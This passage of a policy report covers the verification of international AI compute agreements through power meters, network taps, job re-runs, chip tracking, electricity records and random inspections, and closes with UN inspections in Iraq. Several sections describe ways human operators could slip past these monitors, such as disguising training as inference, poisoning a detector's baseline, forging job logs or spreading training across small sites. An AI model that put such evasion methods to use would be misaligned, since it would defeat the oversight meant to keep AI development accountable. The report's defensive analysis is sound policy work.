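A verifier would watch for much longer than five minutes. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so testing each one separately at a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest facility. The researchers therefore combined the evidence from successive periods and raised an alarm only when the total was strong enough, which kept false alarms to about 0.1% of runs. Against the most effective disguise, this test caught 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day.

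More time would have caught few of the remaining 13%. At certain training speeds, the disguised runs looked so much like inference that evidence against nearly all of them did not build up over time.

In an experiment with a small language model, however, disguising training by making it irregular took 93% more computing to reach the same result, or 81% more with tuned settings. If the 93% increase held for large models, 1.5 × 10^25 hidden FLOP would achieve only as much as 8 × 10^24 in ordinary training. A developer would have to accept a weaker model or hide more computing, which would leave a larger gap in its accounts.

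These results come from simulated power use. The researchers based the training simulation on published measurements but had to devise the inference simulation themselves, and they had no readings from a real facility to test either one against. Batteries or other equipment that smooths a data centre's power use could also remove the rhythm before it reached the meter. In that case the verifier would need a meter closer to the chips.

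Even a perfect meter would detect only a regular pattern, which bulk inference and some scientific calculations can also produce. The researchers simulated five kinds of work that resembled training but produced no trained model, and tested three more elaborate detectors on them. Each labelled at least 97% of the recordings as training.

The method is also much less useful where some training is allowed. Larkfield openly trains Lark 4 in its main data centre, so an auditor would expect a training rhythm there. In the simulations, the hidden run was the facility's dominant job, and the normal background included several small training runs that together used 5% of peak power. The study therefore does not show that a meter could find the missing 5% in the earlier example. Kimpson and colleagues add that total energy use, which might help with such cases, limits hidden computing only weakly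 when the operator is trying to deceive the verifier.

### Learning what permitted work looks like

Monitors can also record the electrical readings of permitted work and raise an alarm when later readings differ. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested this on a single Nvidia H200, a newer chip than the H100. A sensor clamped to the chip's power cable recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip sat idle, ran inference, trained a small model and did other calculations.

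Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to recordings of idle time and inference. The model scored each five-second window by how unusual it looked. Kimpson then set the alarm threshold so that 5% of the windows in separate recordings of permitted work would exceed it.

The check flagged at least 99.9% of windows containing prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. It did this without examples of any of the disguises, which is an advantage over software that learns to recognise training from labelled examples. Kimpson cites two earlier studies of such software that reported accuracy of 97% and 98%, but in one of them detection fell to 43% against an unfamiliar disguise.

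Kimpson also ran the check continuously, raising an alarm when three of five successive windows looked unusual. The check detected all 188 scored episodes in which training alternated with inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 270,000 a day in a data centre with 100,000 chips, which would be a heavy burden. However, that rate is unreliable because it is based on a single alarm, and less than half an hour of the permitted work was inference. An auditor might monitor a sample of chips, or investigate only when many chips raise alarms together, since a large training run needs thousands of chips at once. Kimpson did not test either approach.

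The greater weakness is the baseline recording. If it leaves out a type of permitted work, the check may raise constant alarms. In one test, the baseline left out idle time, and the check was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle period. These alarms are inconvenient, but the auditor can see that something is wrong.

If the operator secretly trains a model while the auditor is recording the baseline, the check can fail without the auditor noticing. Training windows have high scores, so including them raises the alarm threshold. Kimpson added 18 training windows to 340 windows of permitted work, equivalent to 90 seconds of training in about half an hour. The check then missed every window of one disguised training run and raised no extra alarms on permitted work.

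An honest mistake can have the same effect. When Kimpson used idle time to set the threshold but left it out of the statistical model, the check missed all 188 hidden episodes. The auditor should therefore watch the baseline being recorded, and later run some known training to confirm that the alarm works. That training needs to resemble the work the auditor fears the operator might hide, because with the corrupted baseline the check still caught ordinary training but missed the disguised run.

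The baseline also has to cover normal variation. A baseline recorded on a single day flagged 29% of ordinary inference on other days, while one recorded over several days was much more stable. Kimpson used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, far smaller than the models that concern regulators. A commercial data centre might serve dozens of models, and the auditor would have to record every type of permitted work.

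Neither of the two power studies tested whether a meter could distinguish one model's inference from another's. If Larkfield trained Lark 5 elsewhere and copied it into the data centre, 900 employees' use of it might look much like ordinary use of Lark 4. Detecting Lark 5 would require evidence about the data or the software.

### Network taps

Cankaya and colleagues propose placing a fingerprinting device where a data centre connects to the outside world. The operator would store all the data passing through the device for as long as the agreement required. If the auditor challenged any of that data, a secure facility would check it without showing the auditor its contents.

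The design does not require both sides to trust the same processor. Passive optical splitters would let the operator see exactly what the auditor receives and confirm that only fingerprints are leaving. The device would also rewrite parts of each message's address information and adjust its timing, because an operator could hide data in either. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

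The device would make it harder to remove the results of a hidden job, but would not directly detect the job. A typical 100-gigabit link could carry a 2-terabyte model in under three minutes, so the auditor needs to cover every cable all the time. Someone could also carry the model out on a drive, so the design depends on physically monitoring the building.

Taps inside the data centre could reveal more, because chips exchange large amounts of data during training. The auditor could compare this traffic with the traffic the declared job should produce. Baker and colleagues warn that tapping every connection would require changes to proprietary equipment, some of it in the same package as the chips. If the traffic is encrypted, the operator would also have to share the keys.

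A simpler measure would restrict the connections instead of analysing them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Each group could still answer users' questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need to check the cables but not the developer's code. This would suit a data centre that had declared only inference, but not one that also trains models, like Larkfield's.

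### Re-running declared jobs

An auditor can check that a declared training run is real by repeating small parts of it. The developer supplies its checkpoints, training data and code. The auditor picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeats the training from the earlier one and checks whether it produces the later one. For inference, the auditor can rerun a sample of past prompts on the declared model and compare the answers with the originals.

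Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint every hour during a 90-day run on 100,000 chips, and 5% of the intervals between them are false. An auditor who repeats 60 intervals has about a 95% chance of picking at least one false one (1 − 0.95^60). Repeating them would take 6 million chip-hours, or 250 days on a cluster of 1,000 chips. With a checkpoint every five minutes, repeating 60 intervals would take 21 days on the same cluster, but the developer would have to store nearly 26,000 checkpoints, which at 2 terabytes each would fill about 52 petabytes.

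Random tests could still miss a forged record that is inconsistent at only a few points. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest adding checks on every interval that need little compute, such as whether each checkpoint shows signs of having learned from the data that came just before it. They also recommend that developers use a verifiably random starting point and data order, which makes a false history harder to construct. Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments. A fixed random order also does not work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates training data as it goes.

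An honest run may not give exactly the same results when repeated, because different chips can round numbers differently or perform operations in a different order. The auditor needs to know how much variation is normal before treating a mismatch as evidence of cheating.

Re-running declared jobs helps an auditor account for a data centre's computing because it shows how much of the declared work was real. Kimpson reports that power-based limits on how much computing could be hidden become much tighter when the auditor can re-run jobs. The auditor must also look for duplicate jobs and unnecessary calculations, since a developer could use either to explain away chip time.

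Work unrelated to AI needs separate checks. A data centre might also run physics simulations or searches for new drugs, and an auditor could repeat samples of those calculations too. Baker and colleagues suggest asking whether the declared work makes sense for the organisation. For example, an AI company that said it had spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations would need to explain why.

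The developer takes the greatest risk with this method, because it has to supply its model, data and code. Baker and colleagues propose a small cluster that both sides help secure. The auditor would provide and protect the machines, and the developer would control what information left the room, ideally only a pass or fail result.

### Security features on the chip

AI chips could also keep their own records. A feature called secure boot allows a chip to start only if its system software is approved. That software could record which code and data each job used, then sign the record with a secret key stored in the chip. If the software recorded every job and the operator could not delete any records, the auditor would have a complete account of the chip's work.

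Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data without showing that data to each other. An auditor could use it to test a model without receiving a copy. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of it, and the UK AI Security Institute has used some of this technology in a pilot with Anthropic.

Baker and colleagues think on-chip records could eventually be the most precise kind of evidence, but doubt that current chips are secure enough. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's Confidential Computing and related security technologies. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after a chip is made, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

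The auditor must also trust the companies that designed and made the chips. That may be acceptable when an American regulator checks an American developer, but it is much harder to accept when the United States and China check each other.

### Secrets and unfinished engineering

Separate meters and taps avoid some of these problems because engineers can design them for security and add them to existing chips. But an operator will worry that such a device could be used to spy on its work or sabotage its equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest simple, open designs that both sides can inspect, with auditors reading the results on site under supervision. A precise system might need millions of sensors, one for every chip. One sensor for each server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

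Many of the technical problems that Baker and colleagues listed in July 2025 remain difficult. Engineers need to predict the best utilisation and power pattern for a given job, detect code or data designed to fool a re-run, and work out from network traffic whether a cluster ran only the declared job. They also need suitable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and secure clusters that rival governments would both trust. For on-chip checks, they need a way to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design. Baker and colleagues found that most of these problems had received little or no research. Kimpson's two studies have since made progress on power sensing, though only in simulation and on one chip.

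Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most verification methods needed years of research, but argued that greater physical access could often substitute for missing technology. An auditor who can enter the data centre, trace its cables and check the running machines against the job log does not have to wait for a tamper-proof chip to be developed.

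## Finding undeclared chips and data centres

Checks inside a declared data centre cannot find an undeclared one. If Larkfield trains Lark 5 on its rented cluster abroad, the meters and network taps at its main site will record nothing unusual, so investigators will first have to find the cluster. They could trace chips from the factory and try to locate any that are missing, or look for buildings that draw power and give off heat like a data centre.

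### Following chips from the factory

Chips are the natural place to start, because every hidden data centre needs them and very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list the narrow points in the supply chain. Besides ASML's machines and TSMC's factories, production depends on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor and its memory into one unit. Inspectors at these companies could record each new chip and follow it through testing, packaging and sale to the data centre where its owner installs it. They could then calculate:

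missing chips = chips made − chips at declared sites − chips in stock or transit − chips confirmed destroyed

Suppose factories make 1 million chips in a year. Inspectors count 930,000 at declared sites and 40,000 in warehouses, and see proof that owners destroyed 10,000. That leaves 20,000 unaccounted for, which would be enough for Larkfield's rented cluster. This calculation resembles the one for "material unaccounted for" in nuclear accounting, but it can point to a secret site because it starts from the manufacturers' figures, not the developer's.

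Millions of chips left the factory before anyone kept such records. For these chips, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting several years of sales records from chip makers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Investigators would compare the records with what owners declare. Governments could also buy broken chips and certify their destruction, so that nobody repairs them for use at an unmonitored site.

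Public researchers have already traced most of the world's advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten use counts by Epoch AI, a research organisation, which put the total at 20.2 million chips and traced 15.7 million of them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

Finding the buildings that house the chips is harder. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounts for about 3 million chips, or 15% of the total. More than 12 million others have a known owner but no catalogued address. This gap overstates the difficulty, because the catalogue covers only large sites that researchers could confirm from public sources, and a government could ask the owners for addresses.

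Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could also trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is loose, because a million chips as fast as an H100, running at 40% of full speed, could perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, 30 times the threshold in the American state laws. It also doesn't count chips that a known owner keeps at an unreported site.

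### Smuggled chips

Smuggling can remove large numbers of chips from the sales records. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China in breach of these rules by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity and a third of China's.

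Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China using two methods, one based on chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other on chips reaching Chinese buyers. For the first, it added up the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered this figure to account for false allegations and failed shipments, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. For the second, it multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The first method gave a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000, and the final estimate combines the two.

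The supply-side figure depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected. If 150,000 of the alleged chips reached China and made up a quarter of all smuggled chips, the total would be 600,000. If they made up a tenth, it would be 1.5 million, and if they made up four-fifths, it would be less than 190,000. Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10% to 80% plausible. Its central value of about 25% draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud because direct evidence about chips is lacking.

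One of the largest cases came from comparing imports with an inventory. Bloomberg, cited by Epoch AI, reported that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown where the other 50,000 went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China. Still, the comparison gave investigators a specific discrepancy to look into, and it didn't require satellite images or informants.

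A chip smuggled into China is not necessarily undeclared. China's government may know exactly where it is, and selling such chips is legal there. But inspectors working under an international agreement would look for the chip in the wrong country if they relied on American sales records.

Changes in the export rules also affect how many chips are smuggled. The United States tightened the rules in October 2023, and in April 2025 it began requiring licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips over the next three months. The United States lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, and China then restricted imports of the chip. In April 2026, Epoch AI wrote that the controls had loosened on paper. At that time, the controls also generally allowed Chinese customers to rent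 chips in data centres outside China, and the smuggling estimate excludes those chips.

### Checking where a chip is

Reply times could help to verify a chip's location. A trusted server would send the chip a random message, and the chip would sign it with a secret key and send it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 km away, since the message travels both ways. An operator who delays the reply can only make the chip seem more distant. Measurements from several servers in different places could show that a chip registered in Singapore had left the region, but not which building it was in.

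Chips now in use do not have location tracking. Scher and colleagues think manufacturers could add some tracking to modern chips through software updates, but owners could decline the update and a capable government could probably defeat the tracking. Rahman (2026) is more pessimistic in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, noting that manufacturers can add the checks only to chips that already have suitable firmware, the built-in software that controls them. Millions of chips without such firmware will stay in service for years.

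Investigators can also learn from chips that stop replying. If 5,000 chips from one buyer stopped replying in the same week, inspectors could ask to see them. The explanation might be innocent, because chips also stop replying when they break or are put in storage.

### How small a site matters

The rule that investigators are enforcing determines how small a site they need to find. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards AI far more capable than people. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

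Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of full speed, they would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and five years to perform 10^24. The limit therefore makes it hard for a single unmonitored group to break the training ban, but enforcing it requires searching for sites 2,500 times smaller than Larkfield's main data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten list two less demanding proposals, which would prohibit training only above 10^27 FLOP and would start regulating clusters at roughly 100 or 1,000 H100s.

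### Looking from above

A large data centre is hard to disguise because it has to get rid of so much heat. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the cooling equipment needed by data centres of different sizes with that on ordinary buildings.

| Size of site | Power | Visible cooling equipment | What else looks like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very little, on a building of only 2,000 square metres |
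| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | Ordinary air conditioning; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container |

Some researchers judge that investigators can find most sites above 10 MW if nobody is deliberately concealing them, but that smaller sites are much harder to detect. They allow 1 kW for each chip, which would put 10,000 chips at a 10 MW site. If cooling and other equipment bring the total to 1.6 kW per chip, the same site holds only about 6,000 H100s, and Larkfield's subsidiary, with 8,000, would be just large enough to stand out.

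Part of the evidence for the 10 MW figure comes from a classifier by Joshua Clymer, a program for recognising data centres. It recognised every one in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four is a very small sample, and a program that recognises half of all small data centres would still miss all four about 6% of the time. None of the four was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test does not show where in that range recognition starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

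The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that ordinary satellite photographs are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, even those of 50 to 100 MW, because the buildings can look too generic. The photographs do not show chips, and some designs lack obvious cooling equipment.

The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because recognising a data centre in a test set is easier than searching a country. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings, so a program that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce about 5,900 false leads, and investigators would need other information to decide which to pursue. Heat-sensing satellites might help. The company SatVu launched one in March 2026 that can distinguish features 3.5 metres across, but nobody has yet shown how well it separates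 data centres from other industrial buildings.

Imagery works better when investigators are checking a claim about a known site. An aerial survey in 2025 photographed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, although the company had been offered permits for only 15. The builder of the Ajman data centre in the United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that the steel structure was complete, but satellite images showed that the foundations were unfinished.

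### Permits, purchases and intelligence

Investigators usually find a data centre's address in documents, because a company building a large one needs planning permission, a grid connection and often permits for backup generators. In Memphis, the local utility published a map of the substations serving Colossus, with their capacities. Epoch AI used permits and company announcements to find candidate sites, then examined them in satellite images. There are fewer documents for smaller sites, particularly if the owner puts chips in an existing building.

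Governments can use sources that researchers lack. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing technicians and equipment suppliers, watching the black market, and having officers pose as buyers or sellers of chips. Tax and banking records can also reveal large purchases. Rahman compares this with anti-money-laundering work, where investigators look for people who split a large payment into small ones to stay below a reporting limit.

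National intelligence led inspectors to most of the hidden nuclear sites, and it would probably matter as much for finding undeclared data centres. Scher and colleagues want governments to start looking for each other's computing clusters before any agreement takes effect, so that they can check the first declarations against what they have found. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a deliberately concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. Their estimate relies on public information, so it may understate what intelligence agencies can find.

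### What electricity records can show

Electricity records might reveal much smaller sites than satellites can. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, examined the smallest group of chips that would escape registration under the proposed agreement. A server with eight H100s uses about 1 kW per chip in practice, including its memory and fans. Sixteen chips therefore need about 16 kW, or about 26 kW with cooling. An average American household uses about 1.2 kW, so the site would use about as much as 20 homes.

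Parshall concludes that such a site could not plausibly run on a household connection. It could pass for a business, since about 943,000 American commercial buildings use more than 25 kW on average. But most businesses use far less power at night, while a training site runs around the clock. The difference appears in the load factor:

load factor = average power ÷ peak power

A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5, while a site that trains continuously has a load factor close to 1. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If that share held for the roughly 492,000 American buildings of that size, inspectors would have about 3,700 to check. However, the sample consisted mostly of universities and public buildings, and it left out buildings between 25 and 50 kW, a range that would include a site with 16 chips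 on its own meter.

Utilities already find hidden loads of this size or smaller. According to court filings, Sacramento's utility helped police find cannabis growers by giving them lists of homes that used more than 2,800 kWh a month, an average of about 3.8 kW. In British Columbia, growers were stealing about 850 GWh of electricity a year by the early 2010s, and Parshall estimates that each site used 20 to 40 kW. The utility, BC Hydro, installed smart meters and later compared the energy entering each local power line with the energy recorded by customers' meters on that line. It credits the programme with cutting theft by more than 80%, although most of the drop came before the line-by-line comparison was ready.

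The Canadian case is weaker evidence than it appears, because comparing supply with bills exposes only electricity that nobody pays for. A hidden data centre that paid its bills would leave no gap. Utilities also had a financial reason to look for thieves, whereas a regulator would have to order them to look for paying customers with unusual electricity use. China's crackdown on cryptocurrency mining in 2021 is a closer parallel. In June, Sichuan province ordered the closure of 26 projects that the state grid company had flagged, and by August China's recorded share of Bitcoin mining was almost zero. In September, the national government told officials to search for abnormal electricity use. The recorded share was back at 22% that month, which researchers at Cambridge took as a sign of significant underground activity.

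A hidden group of chips could also share a meter with a larger business. Parshall assumes that utilities would notice an addition of 20% or more to a customer's load but not a smaller one. Parshall tested a simple alarm for such increases, which missed between 17% and 26% of the sites it should have caught.

Faster meters could be used to look for the regular rhythm of training, as they can be inside a declared data centre, but they are not ready for use across a country. In one series of tests, Parshall set the alarm to allow about one false warning a day on each line. At that rate, the 200,000 local lines in the United States would produce about 6 million false warnings a month.

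### Random inspections

Inspectors can still find some of the sites that records miss by visiting buildings at random. Suppose N buildings could each conceal a group of chips, and d of them do. Inspectors visit n of the N, chosen at random, without going to any building twice. A particular hidden site escapes with probability 1 − n/N. If d is small compared with N, all d escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Let β be the largest chance of missing every site that the inspectors will accept. Then:

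(1 − n/N)^d = β

Solving for n gives:

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough power to conceal a group of 16 chips, and that a run of 10^26 FLOP lasting two years would need about 130 groups. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, β is 0.05:

n ≈ 235,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/130)) ≈ 5,350

That is about 2,700 inspections a year. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000.

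When d is large and β is 0.05, n is close to 3N/d. Halving the number of hidden sites therefore nearly doubles the number of visits needed, and small runs are the hardest to catch. Inspectors may also fail to recognise a hidden site when they visit it. If they recognise it with probability q on each visit, they need about 1/q times as many visits, provided the run uses more than a few sites. Parshall calculated the number of inspections a year for several cases, all with 16 chips at each site.

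| Size of run | Hidden sites | Every visit succeeds | Three in four succeed | Half succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 32,149 | 48,224 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 3,532 | 5,297 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 356 | 534 |

The proposed agreement would be difficult to enforce at its own limit. Three groups of 16 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 20 months. By the same formula, inspectors would need about 148,000 visits, or 74,000 a year, to have a 95% chance of finding one of the groups within two years.

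The figures in the table also assume that inspectors know the size of the hidden sites. If they don't, detecting a run of 10^26 FLOP requires about 6,700 inspections a year, and detecting one of 10^25 requires about 40,000. Using the simple electricity alarm would roughly double the table's figures, because inspectors would also have to inspect businesses that it had wrongly cleared. If it were also true that only half the visits succeeded, the totals would be about four times the table's first column of inspection figures. A run of 10^26 would still need fewer visits than OSHA makes, but one of 10^25 would need almost 100,000 a year.

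A violator would gain little by hurrying. To finish in six months instead of two years, it would need about four times as many sites. Inspectors would have a quarter of the time but need only about a quarter as many visits, so their yearly workload would stay about the same.

Whether a 95% chance of detection is high enough depends on the violator's incentives. On a simple calculation, a rational violator goes ahead if the chance of being caught is less than gain ÷ (gain + penalty). If a secret model were worth nine times the penalty, a 90% chance of detection would be just enough to deter the violator. With 130 hidden sites, raising the target from 95% to 99% would increase the number of inspections from about 5,350 to 8,200, which may be easier than getting governments to agree to a harsher penalty.

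### Training across many small sites

Random inspection matters only if developers can train a large model at many small sites. In ordinary training, chips exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine compressed summaries of the changes. The copies drift apart between exchanges, so averaging them loses some of what each has learned.

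Rahman built a simulator to estimate that cost, assuming home-quality internet connections and no site above the 16-H100 limit. The hardware would cost about $1.6 million for a run of 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 (about three times the cost of training in one place) and $3.8 billion for 10^26. Because each site would have so little memory, a developer attempting the 10^26 run would have to train a smaller model for longer than is efficient, and the result would be only as good as an ordinary run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

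These estimates go well beyond what researchers have demonstrated. The largest published run of this kind that Rahman found used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/200 of 10^26 FLOP. The simulator's main efficiency figures come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. Rahman is confident that developers could cross the existing thresholds this way but much less certain of the cost above 10^26 FLOP.

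The number of sites is also uncertain, and it matters a lot to inspectors. At 10^26, Rahman assumes slow connections and estimates thousands of sites, while Parshall uses a modified version of the same simulator with faster connections and estimates about 130. If Rahman's figure is right, fewer than 100 random inspections a year would probably find one of the sites. A violator with better connections needs fewer sites, so inspectors should plan for Parshall's number or a lower one.

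Rahman doubts that limiting internet speeds or monitoring traffic would help, because the sites need no more bandwidth than many households have and most traffic is encrypted. Rahman recommends tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers, making short-notice inspections, and requiring owners to register clusters that exceed a limit on memory as well as on speed. The memory limit would raise the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run by about 50% and require about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. Parshall's calculations for sites that comply with the agreement already include such a limit.

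Spreading a project across more sites increases the number of people who might reveal it. Rahman expects a distributed project to need a much larger workforce than a single data centre. That may be an overestimate, because by Parshall's figures a group of 16 chips needs a technician only about once a year, and one or two people could maintain 130 such groups. But electricians, landlords and internet providers would also see the equipment, and discovering one site could lead investigators to others.

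*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests that if a developer splits a training run among several cloud companies, patterns in the data passing between the rented clusters might reveal that the clusters are working on the same run, provided that the companies share information.

Some sceptics think these methods defeat the whole approach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Mueller's argument that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require unrealistic control over computing in general. This is overstated for the largest projects, which would still need thousands of scarce chips and a great deal of money. It is much more convincing for runs around 10^24 FLOP, which need only a few small sites and produce more capable models as training methods improve.

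### Privacy, cost and uncooperative governments

Searching electricity records exposes many innocent people to suspicion. Sacramento's utility lowered its threshold for suspicion from 7,000 to 2,800 kWh a month between 2014 and 2023, according to the court filings, and the practice led to a lawsuit. A search for data centres could exclude household meters, because a group of 16 chips uses far more power than a home. Parshall notes that American law protects businesses less than homes against searches, and that officials can obtain administrative warrants to inspect businesses. Other countries may be stricter. Even this narrower search would send inspectors to thousands of businesses that had done nothing wrong.

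The cost seems manageable for large runs. About 85% of commercial meters in the United States are already smart meters, and most of Parshall's checks need readings only every 15 minutes or hourly. Inspectors would need enough training to recognise AI hardware among ordinary servers, but 2,700 visits a year is less than a tenth of the number OSHA makes. Detecting a run of 10^25 would require 24,000 or more visits a year. That would be a major national programme, and governments would have to decide whether a model of that size justified it.

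A site that generates its own electricity would not appear in grid records. Parshall leaves this case for later research. Large generators are often visible, as the turbines in Memphis were, and they need fuel and usually permits. Nobody has estimated how reliably investigators could find small generators.

The hardest case is a government hiding its own project. Parshall's method assumes trustworthy meter readings, but a government could withhold or falsify them and keep inspectors out. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes and chip registries with location checks as highly effective against private groups. Against states, the ratings fall to medium for registries and low for whistleblower programmes, because foreign programmes may be unable to reach potential whistleblowers.

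Investigators can use satellites and foreign intelligence without a government's permission, but these work best on large sites. Chip records can help find smaller sites if the supplier is abroad, since even a classified project needs chips. Foreign suppliers' records don't cover chips that a country makes for itself. Huawei already produces AI chips in China, so American investigators would need access to its production records to work out how many chips were unaccounted for.

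## How far a search can show that nothing is hidden

Investigators may trace chips, study electricity records and visit buildings without finding a hidden project, either because none exists or because they missed it. The more likely their search was to find a project if one existed, the more an empty result should reassure them.

### Failed searches as evidence

Suppose investigators think there is a 10% chance that Larkfield has a hidden project. They compare chip sales with its declared stock, interview its staff and examine electricity records. If a project exists, these checks would miss it with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. Assume that the checks never raise a false alarm, and that they fail independently, so that a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely. All three would then miss a real project with probability 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.09. If they find nothing, the chance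 that a project exists is:

(0.1 × 0.09) ÷ (0.1 × 0.09 + 0.9) ≈ 0.01

Suppose 1,000 developers are in Larkfield's position and 100 of them have hidden projects. If the checks catch 91 of those, nine of the 909 developers with clean results, or about 1%, still have hidden projects.

The chance that a hidden project remains after a clean search depends heavily on the starting estimate. Someone who began by thinking a hidden project was 50% likely should still put the chance at about 8% after the same three checks find nothing, and someone who began at 90% should put it at about 45%. Two governments can therefore reason correctly from the same clean report and still disagree about whether to believe the developer.

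How much a clean result shows also depends on the size of the project. Checks that would usually find a project with 20,000 chips may usually miss one with 500. If the three checks would miss a small project with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.95, a clean result lowers the probability that such a project exists only from 10% to about 8%. Investigators should therefore state the smallest project that their search would probably have found.

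### Checks that fail together

The 1% figure depends on the checks failing independently. At the other extreme, the other two checks miss every project that the best check misses. The chance that all three miss a real project is then 0.3, the same as with the best check alone, and a clean result leaves a probability of 0.03 ÷ 0.93, or about 3%, that a hidden project exists.

Real checks often share a weakness. One auditor might add up the chip-hours in Larkfield's job logs, another might use the logs to see who ran each model, and a third might use them to choose engineers to interview. Well-forged logs could defeat all three checks. If a developer with a hidden project has a 20% chance of forging the logs that well, even a hundred more checks of the same logs cannot bring the probability of a hidden project below about 2%. A single check of an unrelated source, such as a supplier's delivery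 records, would halve that probability even if it missed half of all hidden projects.

Baker and colleagues designed their verification scheme around this problem. It has six "largely independent" layers: security features on chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. But some layers can fail together. A project known to only ten loyal people could escape both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, and taps and meters at declared sites would both miss a project elsewhere.

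### Iraq before and after the invasion

UN inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002, after four years away. The IAEA looked for nuclear work, while a UN commission called UNMOVIC, led by Hans Blix, looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. In January 2003, Blix reported that Iraq had given inspectors access to every site they wanted to see, promptly in all cases but one (UN News, *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'*, 2003).

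In March 2003 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that nuclear inspectors had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Kelley describes several kinds of evidence behind this view, and no single forged record could have produced them all. The agency had years of records on Iraq's nuclear workers and buildings. Samples from Iraq's waterways had shown no sign of secret plutonium production. Early in 2003, inspectors also searched Iraqi trading companies and obtained a large collection of files that contradicted Western claims of a current programme.

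Blix could not offer the same assurance about chemical and biological weapons. Iraq said it had destroyed its stocks in 1991, but it had destroyed much of them without inspectors present and could not document the quantities. Blix told the Council that unaccounted-for weapons did not necessarily exist, but that he could not rule them out. By March he considered Iraq's cooperation active, though not "immediate", and thought the main remaining tasks would take "not years, nor weeks, but months", according to UN News' *Blix welcomes accelerated cooperation by Iraq, but says unresolved issues remain* (2003). The UN withdrew its inspectors on 18 March, before this work was finished, and the US-led invasion began the next day.

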